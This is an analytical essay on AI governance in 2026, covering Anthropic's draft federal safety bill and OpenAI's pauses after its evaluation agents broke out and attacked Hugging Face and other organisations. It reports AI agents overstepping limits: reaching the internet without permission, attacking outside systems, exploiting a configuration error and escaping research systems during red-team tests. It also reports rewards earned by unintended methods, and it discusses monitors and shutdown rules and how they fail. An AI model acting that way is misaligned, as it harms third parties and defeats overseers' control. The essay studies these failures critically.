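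thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, tests the thresholds against the break-in at Hugging Face, which caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage. On that reading, an incident that alarmed the whole industry would not have been enough for a court order. Developers would have had to report it, however, because the draft requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

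The evaluators may be the government's only means of observing a company from the inside, but the company could choose and pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and they wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, whom Stanciuc cites, said that auditors would therefore compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse. He accepted that it was probably time to re-evaluate the thresholds, and said Anthropic would also look for ways to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. He compared the proposed orders to the urgent orders courts can issue over dangerous workplaces. Thezvi answered that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards,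 because a mistake with a frontier model, unlike ordinary workplace dangers, may be permanent.

The federal government has already done something like this without a dedicated law. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that export controls made two Anthropic models unavailable from 12 June 2026 until 1 July. Anthropic therefore has reason to want a judge involved. Wiblin accepts that some officials are hostile to the company and might use unchecked power to extract political concessions. He suggests letting state attorneys general petition the same court. That seems a sensible compromise, because a judge would still protect companies from abuse, but one reluctant official could no longer block every case.

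The draft lists halting a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but a drafting gap means that clause isn't connected to the part that overrides state law. Cimino promised clearer wording to protect the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Wiblin notes that the promise doesn't cover a state's power to order a shutdown.

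Some critics thought the bill went too far. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, warned that a lower threshold for what counts as a frontier system could catch much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. Yet the June proposal behind the bill would have covered few start-ups, because it applied only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

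Bullock called Anthropic's draft federal AI safety law "pretty reasonable," according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. He said it went further than anything other frontier developers had done but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. In early November it was still an early private draft, one of several proposals in Congress. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for a court order barring the company from further testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards. If a judge granted the order, OpenAI's directors would have to follow a rule they hadn't written and couldn't revise.

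## The decisions to pause and hold back models in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its own work several times in 2026 without a court order. Earlier in the year, its staff had seen signs of trouble and let the work continue. The company made both kinds of decision within about four months, while its models were improving quickly, so 2026 is the best test so far of whether rapid progress leads developers to make bad decisions.

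The trouble came from a test of hacking ability, during which OpenAI's agents reached systems belonging to other organisations, among them Hugging Face.

### Eight weeks from the first sign to the announcement

OpenAI published its account of the accident in a technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises what staff saw in May and June, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates in July.

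| Date in 2026 | What people knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 8 to 13 July | OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face | Testing continued |
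| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in | It announced the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI knew of the break-in but not of its own part in it | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A second internal tool raised an alert at OpenAI | Staff investigated |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | They began shutting systems down |
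| 21 July | OpenAI knew the outline of what had happened | It took responsibility in public |

OpenAI took 23 days after the June alert to learn that its agents were responsible for the break-in, and by then the victim had already announced it. OpenAI told the public within a day of finding out.

The on-call staff in June had to weigh a small, certain cost against a large, unlikely one. The computing OpenAI used to investigate the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to experts cited in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Suppose stopping the evaluation for a day would have cost $100,000 (an invented figure). Even if the only harm were a $4 million investigation, stopping made sense if it had more than a 2.5% chance of preventing the accident (100,000 / 4,000,000). Any damage to other organisations would lower that threshold.

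The pattern is easier to see in hindsight. If the June responders hadn't heard what a team had seen in May, the event would have looked isolated to them. OpenAI acknowledged in its report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's monitoring also reflected an older view of where the danger lay. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on models that staff were using and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and hadn't monitored every run in which a model used tools. Those priorities were sensible while a model under evaluation could do little harm. Rapid progress probably contributed to the gap, because the models became more capable before anyone updated the priorities.

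Nearly all the evidence about the decisions in May and June comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The report is a good check on what the agents did that week, but it doesn't show whether the staff who let the evaluation continue in June had good reasons.

OpenAI also took longer to explain the accident than to admit it. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided reporters' questions on 23 July because the investigation was still under way. The full report came five weeks after the first announcement. In October, OpenAI said it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so the problem was much wider than one break-in.

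Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had got into the live systems of real organisations. Axios reports that Meta disclosed something similar. The three companies have very different leaders, owners and boards, so Sam Altman's personality and OpenAI's structure can't fully explain what went wrong. A likelier common cause is that all three were testing much stronger models with methods they had designed for weaker ones.

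### The preparedness team

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them (relayed in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). At the end of July, weeks after the break-in, OpenAI had given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company described the change as streamlining ahead of a share sale.

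OpenAI replied that it had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its report. Nobody disputes that senior specialists now lead the work in each subject, so the disagreement is mostly about whether the people around them still count as a team.

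Before a launch, someone still needs to consider the results from different subjects together. A model might score just below the thresholds for both cybersecurity and self-improvement. Each specialist could correctly report that the model hadn't crossed a threshold, but someone who saw both results might still worry about a model that is nearly able to break into well-defended computers and nearly able to improve its successors. According to OpenAI, Jain and the Safety Advisory Group are both in a position to see both results. That could work well, but it depends heavily on how much time one executive has.

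The reorganisation can't have caused the missed warnings, which came before it. It is more relevant to the decisions that followed.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI's first stop was an emergency measure. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems. Almost any company would do the same if it found an intruder on its network, so the shutdown is weak evidence of caution.

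OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, because its investigators had found that agents in one training run sometimes received rewards after using unintended methods. Such rewards can teach a model to use those methods again, and moving the tests to a safer place wouldn't have fixed that.

| When and why | What stopped | What continued | Length | What allowed a restart |
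|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July: agents had compromised research systems | Frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use the internet | A more limited way of running code, fairly soon | Different for each piece of work | A safety check of each piece of work |
| After the break-in (announced 18 August) | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
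| 7 August: Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity | Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules | Astra work that did | Much of it was still on hold on 18 August | Moving the work to more secure systems |
| August: OpenAI wanted more evidence of good behaviour | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning, for future versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
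| 20 September: a research model had gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Security tests by teams of AI agents | 11 days | Repairs, better monitoring and better shutdown systems |
| 28 September (announcement): GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on safety | Its release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | No end date in the announcement | Meeting OpenAI's own standard |

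Anthropic also delayed the start of a pretraining run by six weeks, longer than OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days. According to Anthropic, no accident forced the delay.

Altman attributed OpenAI's August pause to the speed of development, writing that "model progress is now extremely rapid" in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). He added that the company had always said it would act if capabilities advanced faster than safety. OpenAI also listed rapid progress in its own research among its reasons for strengthening its safeguards. Fast progress can therefore make leaders more careful, at least soon after a safety scare.

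The pauses were short relative to the pace of progress. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in two weeks and 6% in 11 days. These figures probably overstate the progress OpenAI gave up, because researchers could use the time to prepare the next experiments.

The lasting changes may cost more than the pause. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it covers. The company has to pay for this as long as it keeps the policy, so the monitoring is better evidence of a change of mind than a two-week pause.

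The monitoring comes with a rule that might well have changed the decision of 27 June, when staff could let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and they don't have to find an executive first.

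The rule depends on false alarms being rare. If the system checked 10,000 runs a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would get ten false urgent alerts a day (again, invented figures). People who have investigated fifty false alarms in a week will find it easy to be sure that the next alert is false too.

### Astra's four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI handled Astra much faster. Test results from a few days in early August suggested that the model was far better at hacking than its predecessors. On the evening of 6 August the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing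 cyber capabilities* (2026).

In May and June, staff watched agents break rules and carried on, but in August the company acted overnight on only test results and an expert assessment. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's safety framework already defined a Critical result and the required response, while staff had no comparable guidance for a strange message board. The other is that the break-in had happened less than a month earlier and everyone was alert. The two reasons are hard to separate because no model had come this close to the Critical level before the break-in.

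On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, with an explanation in its *Safety overview* (2026). The release came exactly four weeks after the evening when OpenAI couldn't rule out the danger. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay, because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date.

OpenAI's case for release relied heavily on its own tests. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a simulation based on the Hugging Face accident. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

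A score of zero is more reassuring when it comes from more tests. If a model misbehaves with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If OpenAI ran 100 tests, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing them all, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. METR and Redwood found about 1,200 agents on the message board in July. If 1,200 agents each had a 3% chance of going after a forbidden target, about 36 of them would do it. When a company runs a model in such numbers, a board needs to know how many tests produced the score of zero.

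OpenAI also limited its release of Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI warned customers that safeguards would sometimes block legitimate tasks. It applied its existing thresholds to Astra, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was already rewriting the framework. If OpenAI had wanted new rules mainly to release a model, it would have been tempted to change them first.

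### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run under the new requirements. About three weeks later, it had to stop again. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it contained the incident.

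NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) connects the pause with a different disclosure, that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The two explanations are compatible. NPR also dates the pause to the week after 20 September, perhaps because the public heard of it then.

OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. Staff fixed these flaws and improved monitoring. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

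OpenAI made a serious effort to test its own defences this way, and it found real problems. It concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, so more difficult routes may remain. OpenAI alone judged that this was good enough. It announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, which was too late for outsiders to object beforehand. METR and Redwood had found other flaws in an earlier review, and they said in October that they hadn't verified OpenAI's repairs of those either.

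On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI confirmed that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

Customers want a model that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, because it finishes more of their work, but sometimes the obstacle is a safety restriction. A sales executive and a safety tester could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same result. In September, OpenAI gave priority to the safety concern.

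OpenAI's strongest example of caution that year was holding back a finished product because of its behaviour in tests, before any customer had used it and while competitors were releasing new models. The decision probably caused OpenAI to lose ground to those competitors. In November, GPT-6 Astra was fourth in thezvi's comparison of leading models, two months after sharing the lead.

OpenAI also faced outside pressure. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI didn't choose when the public found out, and executives were due to meet President Trump the following day. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI about the July break-in. OpenAI would have had a strong reason to avoid another accident even if its leaders cared only about money.

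### Who decided

According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, executives brief the company's Safety and Security Committee on the tests of major models, and the committee can delay a release. After the break-in, OpenAI (2026) said the committee was overseeing the company's review of the incident.

Nothing more about the committee's part is public. In its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September, OpenAI used "we" when describing what it had concluded, paused and restarted, and did not mention the committee or the board. Altman announced the August pause and Jain explained the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, but they may not have made those decisions. The directors could have insisted on every pause or learned of each one afterwards. Paul Christiano, who had called slowing down a necessary option, joined the committee 11 days before the September pause, but the timing alone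 doesn't show whether he influenced it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers that claim they can stop to provide a named decision-maker, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under observation. The September pause has a date, a length in days and a real stop, but no named decision-maker, so there is no way to know whom to ask why 11 days were enough.

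They also warn against using the number of stops as a score, since a badly run company might need many. They would rather count the decisions that changed after someone objected. By that measure, the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra counts for more than the July shutdown, because researchers objected to a release and the company changed its plan. The decision of 27 June would go in the same record as a warning that changed nothing.

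### Calls for a slower pace

By September, many people in the industry were saying publicly that the pace was too fast. More than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training*, a post on SmarterX's company blog that doesn't show how SmarterX checked the number. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic and said the developers were racing towards systems that could improve themselves.

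Staff who stay aren't necessarily satisfied with their employer's safety work. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic to test whether its alignment methods hold up, stayed, but he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligent system.

Days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry had to improve its most capable models more slowly. He proposed three steps: permanent embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, which it could take alone.

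Amodei asked for a slower pace of AI development in his essay, but explained why it probably wouldn't happen. He thought that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far companies in democracies could slow down, and that the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely.

Altman agreed and matched the promise on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details needed work. Mark Zuckerberg disagreed and suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down. Others argued that companies should concentrate on getting the engineering right and leave the hard questions to independent evaluators.

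The engineering argument has some merit, because better isolation might have prevented the July break-in without slowing any research. But OpenAI improved its isolation in August, and a model still got onto the internet in September. Engineers need time to find the faults in a new defence before a stronger model does, and a slower pace would give them that time.

### What had happened by December

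Anthropic had carried out the first of Amodei's steps by giving METR's staff broad access. OpenAI had brought in outside assessors on narrower terms than Altman had promised. The White House Accord didn't limit how fast the six companies that signed it could improve their models.

There is little sign that the pace fell. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. By then, OpenAI's September pause had been over for two months. Everyone who endorsed slowing frontier development in September had kept working on safety, while the models continued to improve.

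In November, a report suggested that OpenAI's leaders were divided. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* describes Brockman, the company's president, steering it towards cybersecurity and towards what the headline calls a "showdown" over AI safety. It also reports that in August he told Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was ending after eight months.

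The dispute is unconfirmed. Only one outlet has reported it, and OpenAI's posts about its pauses don't mention any disagreement. Companies replace sales chiefs for many reasons, so Dresser's removal isn't evidence that anyone overruled a safety objection. The report shouldn't be used to explain the decisions of August and September.

If the report is right about the direction, though, it points to a conflict of interest. Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a few testers and planned to widen access to people who defend computer systems. Those defenders need good tools, but if OpenAI builds a large business on selling those tools, its revenue will grow each time it lets more people use the ability that its safety staff most want to restrict. The committee would then need to form its own view of who should have access before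 it sees the sales forecasts.

### Whether governance worked

On a favourable reading of 2026, OpenAI's leaders stopped when they had to. They interrupted training twice, restricted Astra because of test results and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, all while competitors kept going. According to OpenAI's own account of its research, the August pause carried out a commitment to slow or stop work that it couldn't make safe. These decisions are evidence against the claim that no company can slow down alone.

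It is evidence only about short pauses, however. OpenAI's two broader training pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days. It held back its largest run for longer, but restarted it within six weeks of learning that its agents were responsible for the break-in. Customers, staff and investors who might have left over a six-month halt had little reason to leave over these. Nobody has yet seen a frontier developer pause long enough to lose its place, so these cases don't weaken the race argument against long pauses, where it was always strongest.

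The less favourable reading, also accurate, is that OpenAI stopped training only after its agents had caused trouble, and that its executives decided when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again. No outsider could have kept training paused on 1 October, and the public didn't know there was anything to object to. If the executives had judged the incident minor on 20 September, as the on-call staff did in June, the work could have continued.

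The timing of the decisions supports the critics on the July break-in and the company on its two Astra models. OpenAI acted before any reported harm when a planned step, such as a release, required someone to review a test result and approve it, but it acted late when trouble arose during ordinary work that could continue without anyone's approval. The 30-minute rule is an attempt to create such an approval step where there wasn't one. Fast progress makes this harder because each stronger model can cause trouble in places where the company hasn't yet thought to require a decision.
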